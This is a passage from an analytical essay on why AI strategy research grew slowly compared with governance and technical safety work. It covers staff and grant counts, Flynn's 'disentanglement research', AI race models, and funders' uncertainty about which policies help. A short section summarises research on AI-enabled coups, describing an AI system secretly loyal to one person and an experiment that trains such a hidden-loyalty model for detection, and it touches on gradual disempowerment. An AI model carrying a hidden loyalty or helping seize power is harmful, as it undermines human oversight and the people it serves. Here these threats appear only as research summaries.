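Judging by the staff counts, non-technical work likely grew faster than technical work between 2022 and 2025, though the difference was probably much smaller than 71% against 26%. This faster growth may not last, because new entrants lean heavily towards technical research. By one estimate from spring 2026, technical fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, and governance and policy fellowships perhaps a few hundred.

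### Grants and events since 2018

Recorded grants for AI governance also grew quickly. They rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020, then more than doubled to $3.6 million the next year. By 2022 they had reached $10.3 million. The 2023 total was $18.4 million, about three-quarters of the $24.6 million that technical safety received that year.

That series makes the rise look steeper than it was because it leaves out the largest governance grant of the period, the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to set up CSET. Spread evenly, the grant adds $11 million a year, bringing governance funding to $12.5 million in 2020 and $29.4 million in 2023. The 2023 total is more than technical safety received, but it is only about 2.4 times the 2020 total, instead of 12 times. Much of CSET's work has little to do with transformative AI, so someone interested only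 in transformative AI could reasonably leave out most of the grant.

By 2025, strategy and technical work were receiving almost equal funding from Coefficient, the largest funder. Its governance and policy team directed over $140 million that year, and its technical safety grants totaled $157 million. The comparison isn't exact, since the governance team also funds some technical projects, such as information security.

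Technical work also started from a low point. Coefficient Giving, the most important funder, told other donors that it was catching up after moving too slowly on technical grants, so those grants had lagged there for a few years. The comparison is hard to extend to 2026 because Coefficient Giving hasn't broken down this year's billion-dollar total by type of work.

Strategy fares much worse in a timeline of the field by the compiler of these grant records. The timeline has 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, an important paper or a new law. The compiler sorted the events into categories, and the share in "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share in technical safety rose to about 60%.

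These percentages represent small numbers of events. The timeline has nine events for 2005–2013, and 67% of them is six. For 2024 to mid-2026 it has 82 events, excluding grants and other payments, and 6% of those is about five. The pace therefore increased, from six events in nine years to about five in two and a half. The share fell because the timeline includes many more events of other kinds.

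The "foundations and strategy" family is also a poor match for strategy research. Besides macrostrategy and forecasting, it includes two kinds of technical work. One is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, and the other is value learning, in which researchers try to get machines to infer what people want. Agent foundations faded after 2021 as researchers turned to experiments on large language models, so part of the family's decline is a shift from one kind of technical work to another.

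The timeline's compiler warns that its event counts reflect how much someone recorded, which may differ from how much happened. The timeline may undercount strategy work from 2024 and 2025, because the compiler took research milestones for those years from a review of technical AI safety and governance events from official documents, but had no similar source for important strategy papers. The compiler also took new organisations from the 2025 staff count, so the timeline and that count aren't independent evidence.

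Governance is much better represented on the timeline, with 5 of 33 events in 2022–2023 and 26 of 82 in 2024–2026. Most of these are international summits, laws and promises by AI companies. A law is a sign that governments are paying attention to AI, but it is little evidence of how many people are researching it.

Sorting the grants by direction doesn't show how much money strategy received. Of $764 million in recorded grants, $326 million falls under field-building. Much of that is Britain's £100 million for its AI taskforce, which later did a great deal of technical testing. The records show $97 million for evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. They show only about $1 million for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, although researchers published more than 600 papers on it in 2025. This is probably because most interpretability work happens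 inside companies or on general grants that name no topic. If the records can miss so much of one of the busiest technical areas, a small figure for strategy would be weak evidence that it received little money.

Grants and staff counts both show that governance was far behind technical work several years ago and had nearly caught up by 2025. Farquhar's warning about non-technical work therefore no longer holds for governance and policy, even allowing generously for errors in the counts.

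### Strategy in the strict sense

Most of the people behind that growth don't do strategy research. Officials who check whether companies comply with European law work in governance, as do campaigners who lobby for new laws. Neither group is trying to work out how fast the transition to very capable AI will be, or which developments will most affect its outcome.

The 2025 staff list makes it possible to count strategy more narrowly. Seven organisations on it mainly study questions of that sort, or have AI teams that do:

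- Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for very capable AI, with 8 people
- the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, with 5
- Rethink Priorities, a think tank that also works on many other causes, with 5
- the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, with 5
- the Transformative Futures Institute, which works on forecasting, with 4
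- AI Impacts, with 3
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, with 3

Together they have 33 FTEs, about 3% of the roughly 1,100 people on both lists. The European AI Office has 1.5 times as many FTEs.

Any such selection is debatable. For example, the list includes the AI Futures Project under advocacy, and GovAI has published much strategy research as well as policy work. The table below starts with the strict selection and adds other organisations in steps. The 2022 figures come from McAleese and the 2025 figures from the updated lists. Percentages are shares of all technical and non-technical staff in that year.

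| What counts as strategy | 2022 FTEs | 2025 FTEs | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict selection | 19 (5%) | 33 (3%) | 1.7 times |
| Plus GovAI | 29 (8%) | 73 (7%) | 2.5 times |
| Plus Epoch AI's non-technical staff | 33 (9%) | 93 (8%) | 2.8 times |
| Plus CSET and the Leverhulme Centre | 47 (13%) | 138 (12%) | 2.9 times |
| All non-technical work | 86 (24%) | 489 (44%) | 5.7 times |
| For comparison, technical work | 277 (76%) | 620 (56%) | 2.2 times |

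Strategy's share of the whole field fell slightly under every definition except the broadest. Most of the growth in non-technical work happened at organisations that hardly anyone would call strategy groups, such as regulators and campaigns. Strategy compares better with technical work alone, growing more slowly than it under the strict definition but slightly faster once GovAI is included.

The strict row probably overstates the growth of strategy work. Only four of its seven organisations appear on the 2022 list, and their combined staff fell from 19 to 16 because Rethink Priorities went from eight people to five. Of the other three, only the AI Futures Project is new. Forethought and the Transformative Futures Institute existed by 2022 but weren't on that year's list. If those two were already as large as they are now, the 2022 total should be 31, and strict strategy work hardly grew.

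Strategy work may have grown even less than these counts show, because McAleese's 2022 list put all ten researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute under technical work. The institute was the main home of macrostrategy for years before it closed in April 2024. If five of the ten were doing strategy, the strict total for 2022 would be 36, and the strategy field would have shrunk by 2025. Some of those researchers may have carried on the same work elsewhere, including at organisations on the list.

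However, the lists may also undercount strategy researchers. They show none at AI companies, although they place ten people at OpenAI and ten at DeepMind under governance, some of whom may work on long-run questions. The 2025 list counts 15 people doing research at Open Philanthropy, up from five in 2022. Adding all of them to the strict row would give 24 in 2022 and 48 in 2025, which is close to the growth of technical work. The lists probably also omit writers who study strategy without belonging to any organisation.

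The totals are so small that each of these choices affects the result more than the trend does. The choice about GovAI matters most, because it grew from ten people to 40. If a little over half of its staff did strategy research in both 2022 and 2025, strategy work grew as fast as technical work between those years. If the fraction was lower but the same in both years, and nothing else is missing from the strict selection, strategy work fell further behind, as it had in 2016.

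## Research questions that are not yet well defined

One explanation for strategy's slow growth is that newcomers have had little they could usefully work on. Carrick Flynn made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2017. He managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and had been its main recruiter for over a year, so he had seen that the field could use few of the many able people who wanted to work on strategy.

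### Flynn's argument

Strategy researchers want to know how arms races between AI developers work and how to calm them, how openly people should publish AI research, and whether the AI transition will leave one dominant power or several. Flynn thought these questions were enormous, tangled together, and too loosely defined for the methods of existing fields.

Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for research in an area where "the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined". The forum's entry, *Disentanglement research*, still uses his definition. When a reader asked which existing discipline came closest, Flynn replied that it was probably very good analytic philosophy. His other examples included Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear security and Ronald Coase's work in economics.

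Few people can do disentanglement research, according to Flynn. He had tried and failed, and had watched much more capable people struggle. He compared the skill to an aptitude for mathematics or languages, which someone can lack while being brilliant at other things. Good disentanglement was easy to recognise once finished, but the only reliable sign that someone could do it was that they had done it before, so recruiting for it was very hard.

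Other researchers depend on the few who can turn vague problems into well-defined questions. An economist, for example, can do much more with a clearly defined question than with a general worry about how AI will affect the balance of power. Flynn wanted some specialists immediately, including people who knew Chinese politics, forecasting or law, but he expected most people to be more useful later.

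Flynn thought policy work had to wait as well. He didn't know whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory or make developers strictly liable for accidents, and he thought guessing was risky because it is hard to get a law passed after lobbying for its opposite. He made exceptions for three or four recommendations that looked good under almost any strategy, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

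Most people who wanted to help, even extremely talented ones, therefore couldn't contribute directly yet. Flynn advised them to build skills and get into influential positions so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. He thought one good piece of disentanglement research could create work for dozens or hundreds of others.

If Flynn was right, more money alone would not have made strategy research grow much, because newly funded researchers would have had few well-defined questions to work on. Some reviewers of his draft doubted that the shortage was so severe. They disagreed about how many concrete questions were already available and how much the answers would help. If there were plenty, newcomers could have started on those while a few philosophers worked on the questions that were not yet well defined.

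### Taking one question apart

Is a close race between AI developers more dangerous than a clear lead for one of them? This sounds like one question, but it contains at least five:

- How should anyone measure a lead? It could be in months, in computing power or in the quality of the models.
- Do the developers know how far ahead or behind they are?
- Does a rival close behind make a developer take fewer precautions?
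- How much more likely does each skipped precaution make a disaster?
- What would a developer with a clear lead do with it? It might spend the extra time on safety, or use its power to dominate everyone else.

An engineer might answer the fourth question, and a historian or political scientist could help with the last. The third is about incentives, so it suits game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it in eight pages.

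In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

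Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. That is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, unless its lead is at least *e*, in which case it can be completely safe.

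When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If its lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving enmity in the second case lowers the risk to 80%.

A close race is more dangerous than a clear lead, but only if the teams know how close it is. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses its level of safety based on that, and the gap between teams doesn't affect its choice. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety.

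The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Rivalry increases the risk, and extra teams usually do too. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the top row becomes 60%. These percentages can't be used as forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for real companies.

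The model also simplifies a lot. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't cut safety midway if a rival pulls ahead. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model, although in reality a careless loser could presumably cause one too. The race ends when somebody wins, so the model doesn't address the last question on the list, what a leader does with its power.

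Technical safety researchers often start with a much clearer task than strategy researchers do. Someone who wants to build a detector for harmful behaviour in a language model can take a few thousand conversations that people have labelled harmful or harmless, train the detector on half of them and count how many harmful ones it catches in the other half. If a second researcher's detector catches more, with no more false alarms, it is better by that measure. The measure may be a poor guide to safety in real use, but a new student can start improving the score straight away. Strategy researchers who model a race between AI developers and reach opposite conclusions have no comparable data to show which of them is right.

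### What readers objected to

In the comments on Flynn's post, one reader argued that the field might need experience more than theory. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are complicated organisations. The reader, who knew the medical establishment well, thought that ten clever outsiders theorising about it would produce nonsense that someone with years in medicine could refute in minutes.

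This objection applies to part of the race question. A manager at an AI company has a good idea of how much the staff know about their rivals and whether a competitor's new model makes them shorten safety testing, while a theorist has to make assumptions about both. Flynn also wanted people with high-level experience of policy and defence, so he and the reader mainly disagreed about which shortage mattered more. Experience helps less with AI far more capable than people, because nobody has dealt with such AI.

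Other readers thought it might be better to act and correct mistakes than to wait for clarity. One doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear, and warned that the chance to act on some policies might last only one to five years. Another pointed out that China had just published a national AI strategy and that think tanks in Washington were hiring people to work on AI. If careful people stayed silent, others would write the policies and gain influence. Publishing a proposal early would also let critics improve it before any government adopted it.

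Both sides appealed to the difficulty of changing course. Flynn wanted to wait because a bad law might last, while his critics wanted to start because whoever acted first might set the direction for years. The best choice therefore depends on how easily a particular policy can be undone. A rule that expires after two years can be tried as an experiment, but a national AI laboratory is hard to close once it has a building and a thousand staff. The reader who argued for acting early admitted that people may not know in advance which steps they can reverse.

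Several readers complained that disentanglement was itself poorly defined. One searched the websites of two research institutes for the term, found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another suggested an essay test that anyone could take in an afternoon. Flynn had said that good work was easy to recognise afterwards, so the test seems feasible. The skill may have looked rarer than it was because few people had tried the work and shown anyone the result.

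The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". None of carrickflynn's eight forum comments explains why, and he didn't reply there when a reader asked for an update in 2020. He may have given his reasons elsewhere. After the Future of Humanity Institute closed, he wrote that dozens of organisations and thousands of people were continuing its work. That describes a very different field from one that can't use most of its applicants, though he didn't connect the two.

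### Agendas that tried to supply the questions

The year after Flynn's post, the institute published Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a broad list of questions that could be pivotal, with references to published work on each. Dafoe sorted the questions into the technical landscape (what AI can do and what it needs), AI politics (how companies, governments and the public compete or cooperate) and ideal governance (what arrangements we would want if we could choose).

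An earlier draft of the agenda compared the task to building a city, where some people study the price and strength of steel, others study disputes between developers and residents, and others work on the master plan. Dividing the work this way can help newcomers, because a political scientist can study the disputes without knowing much about steel. GovAI, the research group behind the agenda, described the field as "in its infancy" in its 2018 annual report.

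The questions were still not well defined four years later. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) that a lack of high-quality research was holding up progress on his highest priority. He wanted to know how hard it would be to make AI systems behave as intended, and what the first transformative use of AI would be. Good answers would have helped him spend much more money productively. But he found most of the questions "vague, open-ended, and generally intimidating", and didn't think they would suit everyone.

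Karnofsky tried to make these questions less intimidating. *Appendix 1*, a companion document, describes each question's practical uses, gives an example of how to approach it, and notes who is already working on it. One question is what research result would deserve a $1 billion prize. The appendix is close to what Flynn's readers had asked for in 2017. It also suggests that Dafoe's agenda hadn't been enough, since a major funder still thought the most useful questions were extremely hard to investigate.

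### What later researchers did with the race question

The race model created work for other researchers, as Flynn's argument predicts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studied a promise by companies to share extreme profits, using the version of the model in which everyone knows all the capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumptions by varying how "decisive" the race was, meaning how much a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning.

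This changed the result about information. A country that learns its rival's capability may cut safety drastically if the two are close, or compete less if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is usually stronger, so it is safer for countries to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The reverse holds only in highly decisive races. Anyone using the 2013 model to argue for secrecy would therefore need to show that a small lead settles the race.

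Models differ even on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when a country that is behind will use a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the lagging country holds back unless it catches up. According to an early draft of the Emery-Xu paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Stafford and colleagues also found that a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. In the 2013 model, a wider gap never raises the risk.

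Psychological experiments can test some of this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

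The results didn't support either of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so, and when the players themselves were behind.

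The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest statistical model, being ahead made unsafe choices less likely after a round in which both players had chosen safely, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model hurts everyone. The experiment still provides data where there was none, and another laboratory could repeat it with a disaster that hurts every player.

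Other researchers have questioned whether it makes sense to race at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than people think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models governments choosing between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In its model, a catastrophe can harm a country more than a safe win would benefit it. In the 2013 model, a catastrophe is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, so this change gives selfish governments a stronger reason to pause.

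Researchers still have to put numbers into these models, and their choice of numbers can determine the answer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares racing with coordination, using the AI Futures Project's 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. With that figure, racing raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with coordination. With a 25% probability instead, the increase is 21 points. Both results favour coordination, but a government might give up much more to avoid the larger increase.

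The work on races supports one half of Flynn's theory. A few pages of disentanglement research in 2013 gave economists, political scientists and experimenters definite questions to work on. Flynn also expected tractable questions to lead to a clear direction and then to policy recommendations, but that has happened much less here. Researchers can now say which assumptions make a close race dangerous, but they don't agree on which are true.

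### Newer questions, and policy work that didn't wait

Strategy researchers have also begun work on questions that Dafoe's and Karnofsky's lists didn't settle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, examines the danger that a small group in control of the best AI could use it to seize power, a possibility the race model leaves out. One concern is an AI system secretly loyal to one person. Technical researchers can study this by training a model with a hidden loyalty and giving it to a second team to see whether they find it.

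*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human labour, that need shrinks, and people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or an AI rebelling. It is harder to say what experiment would test this. Economists could study how governments funded by oil revenue treat citizens whose taxes they don't need, but oil states differ from an automated economy in many ways.

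MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers more ground and is further from a research plan. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that governments would then face many urgent problems besides keeping AI under control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both their paper and the 2013 race model. A citation is weak evidence that anyone has taken up their questions, since citing a paper takes much less effort than doing a follow-up study.

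Tractable questions are less scarce than they were, at least on some topics. A graduate student who wants to study AI races in 2026 can change one assumption in a published model or rerun an experiment, which was much harder in 2017. But the number of people doing strategy in the strict sense grew little, if at all, between 2022 and 2025, which suggests that a shortage of tractable questions was not the only thing holding the field back.

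The non-technical workforce grew quickly over the same three years, and governments passed laws on AI while researchers were still arguing about the basic questions. Flynn was wrong if he expected policy work to stay stalled until strategy research caught up. But he may have been right that much of it should have waited. That depends on whether the policies people pushed for will do more good than harm.

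## Doubt about which policies would help

A grantmaker may hold back money because nobody can tell whether a policy would do good or harm. In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote that this doubt often kept Open Philanthropy from pursuing a goal in AI governance. For example, he didn't know whether speeding up AI development in general would make the world safer. It might make politics less hostile, because faster economic growth would leave more to share. But it would also leave less time to build and test the technical and political safeguards that very capable AI will need.

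People pursue intermediate goals, such as passing a particular law, because they expect them to improve the eventual outcome of advanced AI. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching such a goal would do good or harm. A donor could waste money on a campaign that fails, but could also do harm by funding a successful campaign for a bad law.

### How a chance of harm changes the value of a grant

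To find a grant's expected value (EV), a funder multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the chance that it does nothing falls to 40%, and its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but each expected unit now costs $50,000.

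Open Philanthropy aimed to fund only grants whose expected benefit per dollar was above a threshold. It hadn't yet settled on one for grants aimed at the long-run future, so this example assumes one unit of benefit per $40,000, or 25 units for a $1 million grant. The table keeps the 40% chance of 100 units of benefit and varies the chance of an equally large harm.

| Chance of harm | Expected value | Cost per unit | Does the grant meet the threshold? |
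|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 30 units | $33,333 | Yes |
| 15% | 25 units | $40,000 | Just |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 | No |
| 40% | 0 units | No benefit on average | No |

A funder following this rule would reject the grant with a 20% chance of harm, even though that grant would do more good than harm on average. If the possible harm were twice as large as the possible benefit, the highest acceptable chance of harm would drop from 15% to 7.5%.

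Muehlhauser encountered sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant would help or harm, more often in governance than in technical safety, though he thought technical grants could involve it too. A funder that applied the same threshold to both would therefore tend to approve more technical grants, even if it cared equally about both.

Open Philanthropy still funded governance, and Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that had at least partly aimed to improve it, 17 of them from 2020. Many supported things that could be useful whichever policies turned out best, such as scholarships, career advice and better-informed advice for governments. Others backed the few goals Open Philanthropy had come to trust, such as better methods for showing that an advanced AI system is reliable. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of these goals, because his expectations about their effects kept changing.

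### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled to find good enough governance grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He identified three bottlenecks.

The first was a shortage of people who shared the funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew out of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a moral priority. Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people would describe themselves as primarily longtermist, and few of those had the skills and interests for AI governance. The vast majority of his governance grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, didn't hold this view.

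People who don't share a funder's concerns can still do excellent work for it if the funder knows what it wants them to achieve. His second bottleneck was that Open Philanthropy often lacked "strategic clarity", meaning it wasn't sure enough which intermediate goals were worth pursuing to spend heavily on them.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely, and about whether anyone could get a system built with familiar methods, but far more capable than people, to reliably share human values. Open Philanthropy didn't need experts to agree before it spent money, but he took their disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard to settle. He thought people working on pandemics had found it easier to agree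 on a strategy.

The third bottleneck was that it was hard to define research projects outsiders could do to find out which goals were good. Suppose a funder asks an economist whether governments should license AI developers. The economist might study the usual concerns with a licence, which are prices, innovation and competition, but the funder wants to know whether licensing would make a catastrophe less likely. To get a useful answer, the funder would have to explain which routes to catastrophe matter and how a licence might affect them, which is much of what it hoped to learn. In a minority of cases, the research also risked spreading dangerous information.

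### Money that waits for answers

Open Philanthropy could spend more on policy once researchers had shown which goals to pursue. But few people could do that research, and the funder couldn't easily define projects for others without already knowing some of what the research was meant to find out.

Muehlhauser's advice to newcomers probably did little to break the circle. He suggested that most people who wanted to do AI strategy research first study many topics, talk to experienced researchers and work in a government or a leading AI company. He had tried the research himself, and wasn't sure that several years of effort by him and others had made the strategy much clearer.

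Doubt about which policies would help is still an odd reason to spend little on strategy research, because a funder that doesn't know whether a goal is good has more to gain from finding out. Research into which goals would help was one of Open Philanthropy's priorities in 2020, and it supported GovAI partly for this reason.

To see how much such research might be worth, suppose a $200,000 study would reveal for certain whether the grant with a 20% chance of harm would help, harm or do nothing. The funder would then make the grant only if it would help, which is 40% of the time. On average, the funder would spend $600,000, including the study, and get 40 units of benefit. That is $15,000 per unit, compared with $50,000 per unit without the study.

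Strategy research is rarely so conclusive. If the study had only a 10% chance of giving a reliable answer, and the funder made a grant only if it got one, each unit would cost $60,000. That is above the $40,000 threshold, so the study wouldn't be worth funding. It would need about a 17% chance of giving a reliable answer to meet the threshold.

The size of the budget changes this result. Suppose the funder is considering 50 such grants for the same goal, and they will all help, all harm or all do nothing. A study with a 1% chance of finding out which would then bring the cost down to $20,000 per unit. These numbers are made up, and they leave out the risk that a study gives a confident wrong answer. But they suggest that a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on policy should be willing to pay for strategy research that will probably fail.

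Doubt about whether a policy would help or harm explains caution about policy grants better than it explains the slow growth of strategy research. It fits the years after 2021 especially badly, because governance and policy work grew quickly between 2022 and 2025 while strategy research in the strict sense hardly grew. If funders had been waiting to learn which policies would help, strategy research should have grown first, since its purpose is to find that out. The shortage of suitable people and the difficulty of defining projects are more plausible causes, and more funding doesn't remove either.

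### Whether anyone had seriously tried

One reader of Muehlhauser's 2021 account disagreed that people had tried hard to work out which intermediate goals to pursue. The reader had helped governments make long-term decisions and thought the work was highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

The reader had seen impressive forecasting, but hardly any of the basic steps that planners take in other fields. Nobody seemed to have listed the plausible goals, described a range of possible near-term futures or run tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis to test a plan. The reader had also asked several research groups, including GovAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about gaps in the field. They repeatedly said that nobody was doing this sort of policy research and that it was another organisation's job.

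The reader had also found it fairly easy to identify goals that seemed good. One was to equip the people with influence over AI to make good decisions when the critical period comes. That goal led to specific policies, such as clarifying who is responsible when armed forces buy AI software.

Muehlhauser replied that little of this work was happening at any given time, but people had done a fair amount privately over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Experts didn't even agree on whether to try to make governments better informed about AI. Some thought it might do harm, while others thought it wouldn't matter much.

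His answer partly supports the reader. Outsiders can't correct or build on work they never see, so repeated private failures are weak evidence that the task is impossible. But the reader's example also shows why agreement may not help a funder much. Hardly anyone objects to equipping decision-makers better, so that goal carries little risk of harm, but it leaves open what they should decide. A goal specific enough to have a large effect, such as slowing AI development, is also more likely to divide experts.

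### Maps of the disagreement

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, tried to sort out why experts wanted different things. Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022) describes 14 views of what to do about transformative AI and leaves a fifteenth place for anything he had missed. Five of them show how far apart the views are:

- **Exploratory:** do more research first, because we know too little to act safely.
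- **Partisan:** choose one developer and help it build transformative AI first, in a safe way or for good ends.
- **Coalitional:** set up a joint programme to build it, so that developers don't race and everyone shares the benefits.
- **Adaptation-enabling:** keep new AI institutions flexible, so that they can change when transformative AI arrives.
- **Containing:** get countries and companies to delay transformative AI or never build it.

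Maas planned to set out the assumptions behind each view, along with historical parallels and recommended actions. A funder could then see whether two experts disagreed about the facts, such as how soon transformative AI will arrive, or about what to do given the same facts.

One reader said he identified with ten of the views and thought people should do nearly everything they recommend. Maas agreed that a mixture made sense while so much was uncertain, but noted that some of the actions conflict. For example, a group that wants laws designed for transformative AI has to talk openly to policymakers about it, while groups with other strategies may prefer to avoid the subject. Backing one developer could also make a joint programme harder to set up.

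Maas distinguished strategic clarity from consensus, where nearly everyone shares one plan, and from coherence, where people with different plans at least avoid undermining each other's work. A donor who wants to support several strategies at once needs coherence more than consensus. For example, the donor could fund both a study of joint development and work on flexible institutions without undermining either.

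Maas weakly preferred a mix of research, technical safety work, flexible institutions and building a capable community. If transformative AI were very close, he would switch to laws specific to it and technical preparation for the first such system. If making it safe looked nearly hopeless, he would switch to containment. The map therefore clarified his choices, but a funder could not use it to determine which of these situations applied. The series stopped after its second post, though Maas said he intended to finish it as a longer report.

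Other researchers have also found that the best policy depends on unknown facts. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, an attempt by one side to gain a strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. Cooperative development does best if transformative AI is far off and fairly easy to make safe. Seeking an advantage becomes more attractive if transformative AI is closer, particularly when international cooperation looks unlikely. A grant to promote cooperation could therefore be excellent or poor depending on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows.

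Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues likewise argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the right policy objectives depend greatly on one's overall view of how to get through the transition safely. According to the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, people who discuss AI strategy still lack a shared vocabulary. Some of the plans it describes would impose controls on exports of computing hardware to China and others would remove them, so if a donor funded advocacy for both, the two efforts would offset each other.

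### Asking experts which goals to fund

Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to ask many experts about the same goals. Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in October and November 2022. The researchers chose people they had reason to believe knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 (47%) replied.

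The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which it defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Respondents could also suggest more goals. They estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage transformative AI well. A respondent might like a goal only because it fits a particular plan, so asking about both goals and plans could help explain disagreements.

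The public announcement of the survey left out the findings. Readers at first had to request access to a folder containing them, and one asked why. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept its rules on sharing the information. It said its view of the risks and benefits had changed, and it had also reached the limit on adding people to the folder. Two training programmes put the survey report on their reading lists.

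Even a high score in this survey would be limited evidence that a goal is good. The respondents came from a small community and may have made the same mistakes. People who think strategy is too uncertain to rate may have been less likely to reply. The survey also came just before the release of ChatGPT, which drew governments' attention to AI. A member of the survey team later warned that this and other events had changed the field so much that readers might find odd omissions.

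Experts agreed much more in a 2023 survey about what AI companies should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues questioned 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society for *New Survey*. Respondents overwhelmingly supported practices such as assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders audit it.

The 2023 survey is consistent with Muehlhauser's account of disagreement. People who want fast AI progress and people who want slow progress can both favour companies testing their models for dangerous abilities. They may still disagree about whether a government should require the tests and what should happen when a model fails. The survey suggests that funders could safely support some governance work before anyone settles the larger questions, though agreement among experts doesn't show that a practice works.

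### How funders came to act without settling the question

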